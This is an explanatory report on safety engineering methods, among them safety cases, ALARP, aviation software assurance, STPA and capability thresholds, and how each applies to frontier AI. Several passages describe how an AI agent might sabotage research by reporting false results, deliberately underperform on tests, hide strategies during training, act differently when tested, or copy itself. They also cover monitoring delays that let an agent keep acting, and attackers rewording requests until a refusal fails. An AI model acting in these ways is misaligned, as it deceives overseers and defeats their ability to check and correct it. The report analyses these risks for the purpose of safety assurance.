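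The inverse proportion is questionable, since it implies that one accident that kills a million people is no worse than 20,000 accidents that kill 50 each. HSE believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, which suggests a limit stricter than 1 in 100 million. But whether a risk is tolerable depends partly on its benefits, so a government that expected enormous benefits from AI might allow a higher risk.

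ALARP could require a great deal of AI developers even without a limit. A safeguard that cut the yearly chance of a million deaths by 1 in 10,000 would prevent 100 deaths a year on average. At £1 million per death and a factor of 10, a developer would have to adopt it unless it cost more than £1 billion a year. But if the safeguard cut the chance by only 1 in 10 million, the developer could reject it if it cost more than £1 million a year. Both reductions are far too small to measure, so how much the developer had to spend would depend on an estimate that is very hard to check.

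Human extinction is harder still because, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a conventional risk assessment would seem to treat it as an infinite loss, even if its probability were negligible. ALARP doesn't seem to ease the problem, though they suggest it does. No finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss, so a developer would have to take every precaution that helped at all, including never building the model.

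### How safety cases spread

Britain formally introduced safety cases in the nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. They became much more common after the fire on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988. Night-shift workers restarted a pump without knowing the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, the fire spread to large gas pipelines, and 167 people died.

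Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, recommended in 1990 that operators be required to submit a safety case for each installation, and regulations in 1992 made this compulsory. The earlier regime had relied heavily on detailed rules about equipment. Such rules are poorly suited to a failure like this one, which came from how two shifts passed on information. An operator who has to argue that the whole platform is safe must consider the handover between shifts as well as the equipment. Safety cases have since spread to cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and other fields.

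A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For the solvent store, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe to keep the drums beside a workshop where forty people work. A supporting claim could be that the sprinkler will control nine fires in ten. The evidence could be the results of test fires and the records of the monthly valve checks. The argument is the reasoning that links this evidence to the claim, which here is that the test fires used the same solvent in similar quantities and the checks show that the water will be on. If the factory later buys a different solvent, anyone reading the case can see which part no longer holds.

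Engineers often diagram the whole safety argument so that a reviewer can trace each claim to its evidence. They are supposed to begin the argument during design and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service.

### Paperwork and confirmation bias

A safety case can also be useless. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the loss, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who worked on it had assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.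 They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and they missed the danger of fuel leaking near a very hot air duct, the most likely cause of the fire.

Nancy Leveson, an MIT safety engineer who has developed her own hazard analysis method, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format itself encourages such failures. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Hazard analysis has the opposite effect because engineers look for ways the system could cause an accident. Leveson also complained that advocates had offered little beyond opinion and anecdote to show that safety cases work.

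The Haddon-Cave review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, with the people who run the system writing them as far as possible. It also proposed calling them "risk cases" to change how people thought about them. The Ministry of Defence later considered risk cases and rejected them.

Other defenders change what goes into the argument. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby ask authors to record possible objections, which they call defeaters, and to deal with each one. One defeater for the sprinkler is that someone may have shut its valve. The monthly check addresses that, but it doesn't show that the sprinkler could cope if every drum burned at once, so that doubt stays in the document for reviewers to see. Feakins and colleagues argue that a good safety case starts from a hazard analysis, so engineers should look for dangers before they argue about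 them. They reserve "paper safety" for documents that merely confirm what the company had already decided.

These replies answer much of Leveson's criticism, since an engineer can do a hazard analysis first and write a safety case afterwards. But the company still has an interest in the conclusion and chooses which doubts to record, and the Nimrod's safety case failed despite having an independent adviser. Leveson's complaint about evidence also stands. *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, an online survey of expert opinion, quotes supporters of safety cases who concede that there is little empirical evidence for them, although most practitioners consider them effective.

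### What a safety case for AI would have to show

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, brought the idea to frontier AI with a framework for arguing that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases alongside frontier safety frameworks. A safety case would show that a particular system is safe, while a frontier safety framework covers the whole company. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, began to sketch safety cases for more advanced models that year. By May 2025, Google DeepMind had committed to producing safety cases for future models that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to similar documents.

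The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it cannot do the harm in question. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* applies this argument to cyberattacks by breaking the main claim into more and more specific ones, each with its own evidence. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't help a beginner break into a company's network, and support this with tests in which beginners try it with the model's help. The argument fails if the tests were too easy to show the model's full ability, or if the model deliberately did badly. It will also stop holding eventually, because each generation of models can do more than the last.

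Feakins and colleagues found a flaw in how that template uses the method. The template includes evidence for its claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A failed test attack shows only that one attack failed, so someone also has to explain why the tested attacks represent the ones real criminals would try.

If a model does have a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards hold. In *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that hires people to try to get past its safeguards and records how much effort they need. The developer then uses a numerical model to estimate from this how much the AI system would still help people who want to misuse it. This connects a test of safeguards to an estimate of harm. Ziosi and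 colleagues found that companies' frameworks seldom make this connection. But the estimate of harm is reliable only if the testers are about as skilled and persistent as real attackers. The developer also has to explain in the safety case how it will notice if this stops being true after release.

**Arguing that a model is unlikely to act harmfully.** The hardest case to make is that a model could cause serious harm by its own actions but won't. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline such an argument for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent by having two AI systems debate research questions in front of a human judge, with rewards that should make honesty the best strategy. The safety case then needs four claims:

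1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the share below a set limit while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

If the agent answers 500 questions a year and the limit on wrong answers is 1%, it could give five wrong answers without exceeding the limit, and a hostile agent might save them for the five questions that mattered most. The fourth claim therefore needs more support than a low average error rate. In the sketch, the agent that runs experiments works in a data centre with no outside connection, and the developer resets the data centre after each run, so that a few errors can't build up into a larger plan.

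The first claim is the weakest. An agent might avoid trying certain winning strategies during training so that the training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and they wrote that they did not yet know how to rule it out. In experiments, debate had helped judges reach correct answers when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but there was little evidence that it helped in the situation that matters most, where the debaters have little or no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet make a strong argument of this kind.

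Joshua Clymer told the survey's author that, for at least five years, developers would be unable to give high assurance that AI far more capable than people would not cause extinction. Clymer nevertheless thought they could be more than 90% confident through a chain of trust, in which people check one AI system, that system helps build and check a more capable one, and so on. But if the chain had ten steps and each was 99% likely to be sound, the chance that all ten were sound would be only about 90%. A 10% doubt is very large by the standards of industries that write safety cases.

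### Published attempts

The most detailed attempt on a real model is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report, which focuses on Claude Opus 4, assesses whether Anthropic's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, and concludes that the risk is very low but "not fully negligible". In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025), Bowman described it as the first report from a leading developer that could reasonably count as a safety case for this kind of risk. Anthropic calls it a risk report because, in other industries, "safety case" suggests rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI lacks.

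The team had expected to make three largely independent arguments: that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that it would be caught if it tried. None was strong enough. Without monitoring, the model could already do considerable harm. Bowman was fairly sure that it had no lasting hidden malice, but could not rule out rare lapses in which something in a conversation made it act out of character. No leading developer had all the monitoring needed to make the third argument convincing.

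The team instead listed nine ways sabotage could begin. The model might, for example, falsify safety research, steal a copy of itself or interfere with a government's decisions. The report made a few dozen smaller claims and combined them to argue that each of the nine was unlikely. The work also revealed that an overlooked problem with file permissions affected two or three of the nine, which gave the company a good reason to fix it. But the conclusion covers sabotage in general only if the nine are representative. The team refined the list repeatedly, but the list may still omit something worse.

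Anthropic's pilot safety case for Claude Opus 4 took about six months and required information from hundreds of people. Anthropic released the model in May 2025 and the report in October, too late to inform the decision to release. The company was practising for future models, and the report notes that company policy did not yet require a safety case for this one. The operator of a North Sea platform, by contrast, has to get its safety case accepted before production starts.

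METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of the pilot report and agreed with its conclusion. It also reviewed Anthropic's 2026 report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which again judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. METR (2026) agreed, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

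That is weak evidence about rare events. If a model caused one major incident a year on average, it would still have about a 92% chance of getting through its first month without one. The evidence is also unavailable before release, when the developer needs it most. A safety case can be right about one danger and still omit a closely related one. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's argument about AI that automates AI research missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

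Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases also start too late. Most of them argue, just before release, that tests have found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft makers test their products too, but aircraft are safe mainly because of how engineers design them. Feakins and colleagues sketch a case that uses evidence from training, release and later monitoring to address two dangers, that a model will help with weapons of mass destruction and that it will only pretend to share its developer's aims. Their advice to start earlier is sound but hard to follow, because AI developers often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour, whereas engineers know how a thicker wing spar changes the load an aircraft can bear. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases depend on stable designs and known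 ways of failing, and offers templates for systems that have neither.

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* also raises Leveson's worry about bias. It argues that researchers who have to write a safety case will start to think like advocates, especially if their company would release the model anyway. It recommends instead a report that sets out the strongest evidence for and against danger, reviewed by outsiders with no financial ties to the company.

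The post also gives the best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers. Evidence about AI risk is scarce, and companies control most of it. If critics have to prove that a model is dangerous, a company can go ahead because nobody has looked hard enough. Requiring the company to prove that the model is safe makes the lack of evidence a reason to stop. British law puts the burden on the operator, and HSE can block the work by rejecting a poor safety case. Redwood Research's objection is much stronger when developers write safety cases voluntarily and can release the model even if the argument fails.

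## The case for assuring how software is designed and built

Most AI safety cases so far rely on tests of a finished model. Aviation regulators don't accept tests of finished aircraft software as sufficient evidence. They expect development assurance, meaning planned checks on how engineers specify, design and write the software, and they don't assign the software a failure probability. Some safety engineers want AI developers to work in a similar way, because no practical amount of testing before release can show that a very dangerous failure is rare enough. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, would also analyse the people and procedures around the software, because accidents can happen even when every part works correctly.

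### Random and systematic failure

A random failure happens when a sound part wears out or breaks. Engineers can't predict which pump will fail next, but they can count how many in 10,000 fail each year and use that rate in a fault tree. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or manufacture. If the drawing specifies a seal that dissolves in the solvent being pumped, every pump built from it, including the spare, will leak.

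Software has only systematic failures. It doesn't wear out, and its faults are present from the start, as the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program that mishandles 29 February has that fault all year. The computer running it can break at random, but that is a hardware failure.

Software still has a meaningful failure rate, because its inputs arrive unpredictably. If a program gives a wrong answer to one input in a million and receives ten inputs a second, it will fail about once every 28 hours. A second copy won't help, since it will give the same wrong answer. Separate teams could write separate versions, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can show that such versions fail independently. Two teams may well make the same mistake on the same difficult case.

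### How standards treat software

DO-178C is the main guidance for aircraft software. It sets five levels of development assurance, based on the worst effect a software error could have. The levels match the FAA's five classes of failure condition.

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition in a decision must be shown to change the outcome by itself |
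| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision must go each way |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement must run |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | No requirement |

Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if both the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them. At level C, one test with both conditions true would run the statement. Level B needs a second test in which the program blocks reverse thrust. Level A needs three tests: one with both conditions true, and one with each condition false while the other is true. Engineers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and look for code that doesn't trace to any requirement. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must do more of the checks.

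None of this produces a failure rate. Level A software has passed the strictest checks, but nobody has shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in places such as chemical plants, combines targets for failure rates with recommended methods. For a system that works continuously, the lowest of its four safety integrity levels allows up to one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest allows up to one in 100 million. Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware failures and compare it with these targets. To control systematic failures, the standard lists methods of design and testing, and recommends the more demanding ones more strongly at higher levels.

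ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) notes that the standard covers both systematic faults and random hardware faults. The standard's levels run from A to D, with D the strictest, which reverses aviation's order. The level depends on how badly a malfunction could hurt people, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, and whether the driver could regain control. A fault that locks the steering at motorway speed would probably rate D because of all three factors.

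### How much testing would be enough

The argument for checking the process depends on some simple arithmetic. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, its chance of getting through N independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. So after N clean trials, one can say with 95% confidence that:

failure rate < 3/N

A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, and about 3 billion to show that it fails less than once in a billion. If each trial is an hour of flight, 3 billion trials would take one aircraft about 340,000 years of continuous flying, or 1,000 aircraft about 340 years.

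The developer also needs a system much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure, while one that is ten times better has a 74% chance. If a single failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

Engineers who fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement may still need impractically long tests. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. The 23rd fault would be so rare that testers would wait an average of 340,000 years to see it.

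Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that about 16 months of testing would reach the same level for a program that receives only one input a day, if a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second. Littlewood concludes more generally, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability people can scientifically justify are "relatively modest".

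In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and warns that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is a fair criticism of relying on process alone. If a team can run 30,000 realistic trials, having good records of how it wrote the code is a poor reason to skip them.

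But the trials must resemble real use. A language model that refuses 30,000 dangerous requests in a row has a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 only for requests drawn in the same way. That rate doesn't apply to an attacker, who will keep rewording a request until one version works, then use that version again. The trials must also be independent. If the 30,000 requests are 300 rewordings each of 100 questions, and the model treats all rewordings of a question alike, the tester has effectively run 100 trials and can claim only a rate below 3%. Even that claim would be unreliable if the model behaved differently when tested.

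An AI developer can collect far more operating experience than an aircraft maker, because a popular chatbot may handle 3 billion messages within days. However, most of that experience comes after release, and someone has to recognise which answers were failures. If a chatbot gives someone useful advice on making a weapon, the user may consider the conversation a success, and the chatbot may not flag it as a failure.

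### Accidents in which no part fails

Development assurance checks whether software does what its requirements say. Leveson worries that the requirements may be wrong, or that parts that each meet their requirements may be dangerous together. She objects to methods such as fault trees mainly because they divide a system into parts and look for ways each could fail.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander was supposed to shut off its descent engines as soon as sensors in its legs detected touchdown. But the jolt of unfolding the legs could also trigger the sensors, long before landing. Engineers expected these false signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. The software also started reading the sensors early, to spread out the processor's work. It apparently treated a false signal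 as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

Early shutdown is the probable explanation. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the investigating board found "compelling evidence" for it but had no flight data to confirm it. Spaceflight Now reported that the sensors gave false signals in four of five later tests of a similar lander.

The same report complicates Leveson's argument. Lockheed Martin had tested the landing gear before launch, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, so no signal appeared. Engineers corrected the wiring but never repeated the test. The loss is good evidence that reliable parts are not enough. But an ordinary test would probably have exposed the problem, so the loss doesn't show that preventing it required a new kind of analysis.

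Leveson and Thomas give many other examples. In one, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them. The ferries came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove the cars, even though the device and the ferries had worked as designed.

### How STPA works

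Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps. Thomas (2024) uses the Mars lander to teach some of them.

The analysts first list the losses people want to prevent, such as the loss of the spacecraft. They then identify hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For the lander, one hazard is reaching the surface too fast. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, in this case that the lander must reach the surface slowly enough to survive.

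Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands control and what feedback the controller receives. On the lander, software commands the engines, and the leg sensors send it feedback. The diagram can also include the engineers who write the requirements and the managers who decide which tests to repeat.

The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. A controller can act unsafely by giving a command, by not giving it, or by giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order. For example, it is unsafe to shut off the engines in the air, to leave them on after landing, or to shut them off several seconds late. A command that lasts for some time, such as firing the engines, can also end too soon or continue too long.

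Finally, the analysts write loss scenarios to explain how each unsafe action could happen. The software might shut off the engines in the air because a false signal corrupts its record of the lander's position. In another scenario, the software gives the right command but a valve sticks. The analysis therefore still covers ordinary component failures, along with wrong assumptions and missing feedback.

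Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at lower cost. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) gives more detailed evidence from a project sponsored by the FAA. About 20 FAA experts and colleagues from NASA and other aviation bodies learned the method and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed, and most thought STPA would catch problems like those of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice.

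These findings are encouraging, but they come largely from surveys of the participants, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. The project did not cover a full certification. A second team repeating the old methods might also have found something new. Thomas and Van Houdt add that STPA needs a facilitator with years of experience, and that the FAA lacked the guidance and expertise to judge an STPA analysis.

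### STPA applied to AI

Researchers have begun to use STPA on AI systems. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest and most rigorously checked case, an AI agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. In the paper's example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to colleagues. The calendar and email tools both work correctly, and the harm comes from combining them.

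Doshi and colleagues derived rules from this analysis. One was that no email may contain information that should be kept from its recipient. Software outside the model would enforce the rules, so the model could not ignore them. The researchers checked a mathematical description of the system with a program that searched every sequence of steps up to a set length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under the rules. But the proof depends on private information being labeled correctly, and the researchers had not yet built the enforcement into a working agent.

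*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts to help safety staff find ways people could lose control of an AI system. Barrett and colleagues demonstrated the prompts on AI agents that monitor chats for an intelligence agency. The framework covers a simple arrangement with one controller and leaves multi-agent systems and self-improving AI for later work. Barrett and colleagues say there can be no evidence yet on whether it would work for AI far more capable than today's.

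The study closest to frontier AI, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026), combines STPA with two related methods to examine a coding agent inside the company that developed it. The company is a generic one, based on published safety frameworks and other public documents. It has substantial safeguards, including monitoring and human review of code.

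One of the methods looks for gaps in a written plan, and it found about 50. The documents mentioned authority to pause or restrict the AI but didn't specify who held it, and they named no one responsible for reporting incidents. They named a controller who could widen an AI system's deployment before an audit, but none who could narrow it.

STPA drew attention to commands that come too late. For example, safety staff might correctly decide to shut down an agent after it has done the damage. If the agent acts every ten seconds and an alert takes 30 minutes to reach them, the agent will have taken 180 actions by then. Testing the model would not reveal this problem, because the delay depends on how the company monitors the agent.

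The third method looks at how ordinary work can weaken safeguards even when nobody breaks them. When a company switches to a new model, its monitoring may still be set up for the old one. A reviewer who reads an agent's explanation before its code may check only whether the code matches the explanation. The same policies shape the agent's permissions, the reviews and the monitoring, so a company that gradually relaxes those policies weakens all three together, a slow form of common-cause failure.

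Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of this happens in a real company. They also used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, and declined to rank the dangers without data from inside a developer. Their findings are best treated as questions for a company to answer. Some take very little effort, such as naming the person who may pause a model, and a company that can't answer them has still learned something important.

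STPA can go wrong when AI does the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use a language model to look for hazards, and identifies dangers such as an unrecorded call to the model or a report issued with unresolved errors. STPA also gives no probability, so a company that has agreed to a numerical limit needs another way to estimate whether it is within that limit.

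### When there is no code to trace

Development assurance is harder to transfer to AI than STPA is, because a neural network learns its behaviour from examples. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe such functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements". An engineer can trace the requirement "allow reverse thrust only on the ground" to particular lines of code, but can trace "recognise a pedestrian" only to millions of numbers, none of which means "pedestrian".

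The coverage tests in DO-178C also lose most of their value, because a simple network runs the same short program of multiplications and additions on every picture. A single picture can therefore execute every statement in the code. Even if the code has no errors, the network may still mistake a pedestrian for a post.

The car safety standard ISO 26262 and its companion ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, do not explicitly mention deep neural networks, according to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026). ISO therefore published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024 to supplement them. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full International Standard.

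*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes ISO/PAS 8800 as moving attention from the code to the data and the tools that process it. Developers define the range of inputs the network must handle, then derive safety requirements from sources including that range, the network's job in the car and weaknesses found in use (*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, 2026). They can then trace a requirement to the data. For example, if a network must recognise pedestrians in five kinds of weather, in four kinds of light and at six distances, the developer can check that the training and test pictures include all 120 combinations. If the network makes no mistakes on 1,000 test pictures of each combination, the 3/N rule gives an error rate below 0.3% for each, provided the pictures are independent and realistic. Showing a rate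 below 1 in 10,000 for every combination would take 3.6 million pictures.

ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the network. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* points out that there is no settled way to do this for cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Suppose the car fails to brake only if the network misses a pedestrian in five consecutive video frames, and the network misses one frame in 100. If the misses were independent, five in a row would happen one time in 10 billion. But a dark coat that hides someone in one frame will probably hide them in the next, so the true rate could be anywhere between that and one in 100. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* calls ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance of its kind, but finds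 that existing standards don't cover all the weaknesses of neural networks.

Aviation is moving more slowly. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that developers have reconciled machine learning with conventional assurance up to level C for a few uses, such as recognising runway signs. It finds conventional assurance insufficient above that level, where an error could kill people.

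A joint committee of SAE International, an American engineering body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation equipment, has worked since 2019 on a standard named ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE, 2025), and the two bodies were then aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). On 2 October 2026 the standard was still a draft, with a new target of 31 December (*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, 2026).

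The draft standard keeps the existing rules for ordinary software and hardware and adds a process for the learned part. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes this process as W-shaped, with two rounds of work and checking. In the first, engineers design and validate the model. In the second, they put it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it there. The second round matters because a network that reads signs correctly on a large computer may make mistakes after engineers compress it to fit a small chip.

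These methods suit a network with a narrow task better than a frontier model. An engineer can list the weather conditions in which a camera must work, but not everything people might ask a chatbot to do. Frontier developers also rely on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and EUROCAE doesn't expect its analysis of how the draft standard handles that technique until June 2027.

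Developers could apply conventional assurance much sooner to the software around a model than to the model itself. The code that restricts an agent's access, records its actions and shuts it down has requirements that an engineer can trace and test. One requirement could be a maximum number of seconds between an alert and a shutdown.

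## The case for tying safeguards to AI capabilities

AI companies have devised their own method for managing the risks of general-purpose models. They test each model for a few especially dangerous abilities, and if it crosses a capability threshold, they apply the safeguards attached to that threshold. Supporters say the method's main advantage is that it doesn't require an estimate of how likely a disaster is, because a company can often measure a dangerous ability before it causes any harm, while the likelihood of harm may be impossible to measure.

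### Measuring abilities before harm occurs

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. To estimate the likelihood of an attack, it would have to know how many people want such a weapon, how skilled they are and how often the police would stop them. Measuring what the model adds is much easier. The company could give 50 biology students the model and another 50 only a search engine, and ask both groups to do a harmless task that needs similar skills. If 20 students succeed with the model and 5 without it, the company learns before release that the model makes a large difference.

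A conditional rule is also easier to agree on. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects none for 30 years can both accept the rule "if a model can do this, we will add these safeguards", because it imposes little burden until a model has the ability. Anthropic (2026) explains that it built its first policy in September 2023 around such if-then commitments because it wanted to address risks that did not exist yet but could emerge quickly.

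The company also hoped the rule would force it to work faster on safety, because staff who wanted to launch a model would need the safeguards to be ready. It reports that this worked for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. To meet its own standard, it developed classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's account of its own success, but the classifiers are a specific safeguard that exists. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, and the frameworks had served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

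### The model in biosafety levels

The table compares Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels with the American biosafety levels on which the company modelled them.

| Level | Biosafety: typical agent and precautions | AI, as Anthropic defined it in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli*; basic hygiene | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | *Salmonella*; restricted access, cabinets for work that could splash | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to be useful |
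| 3 | Tuberculosis; controlled airflow, two sets of self-closing doors | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously |
| 4 | Ebola; sealed laboratory, suits with their own air supply | Not yet defined |

The comparison works in one important respect. A laboratory uses sealed suits for Ebola because of what the virus can do, without first calculating the probability of an escape.

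The comparison fails in other respects. Biologists usually know what a pathogen does before a laboratory orders a sample, whereas a developer learns what a model can do only by training and testing it. A model can also gain abilities after the test, when somebody connects it to new tools. A laboratory tries to keep its pathogens inside the building, but an AI company wants millions of people to use its model. Measures against theft of the model resemble a laboratory's containment, but filters on what users may ask have no obvious equivalent.

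AI safeguards are also less developed than biosafety measures were when American officials wrote down the biosafety levels in 1984. By then, people had already built and run sealed laboratories. Anthropic left its fourth level empty because it didn't know what the safeguards should be. It also quotes the research organisation RAND, which judged the strictest level of protection against model theft to be "currently not possible".

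AI companies could still borrow from the way laboratories choose a biosafety level, which depends on the work as well as the pathogen. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, laboratories could run routine diagnostic tests on patients' samples at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. Similarly, a model may need fewer safeguards when it answers students' questions than when it runs experiments unsupervised. The American government also inspects laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, whereas AI companies classify their own models.

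### What three companies' frameworks contain

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds, but they cover different dangers. The table describes version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
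|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; AI that undermines human control |
| Thresholds | Separate ones for known and novel weapons, and one for each other danger | "High" and "Critical" for each danger | One or more "critical capability levels" for each danger |
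| What crossing one requires | Safeguards the company plans to adopt alone; it recommends stricter ones for the whole industry | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, also during development | Security measures, and a safety case before release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

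Being very good at hacking would be enough for a model to cross a threshold at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, but not at Anthropic. Anthropic's policy covers only the catastrophic risks the company considers most important, and separate rules cover the others.

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for weapons if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A baseline that rises as tools improve can make each new model look like a small step, and a fixed date avoids this. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

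Companies sometimes apply safeguards without knowing whether a model has crossed the capability threshold that requires them. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer on its own. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability as a precaution.

### How Anthropic's policy changed in 2026

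Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* appeared to contain a firm promise. Version 2.2 allowed the company to deploy a model that had crossed a threshold only after implementing the required safeguards. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original statement that its system of levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fall behind.

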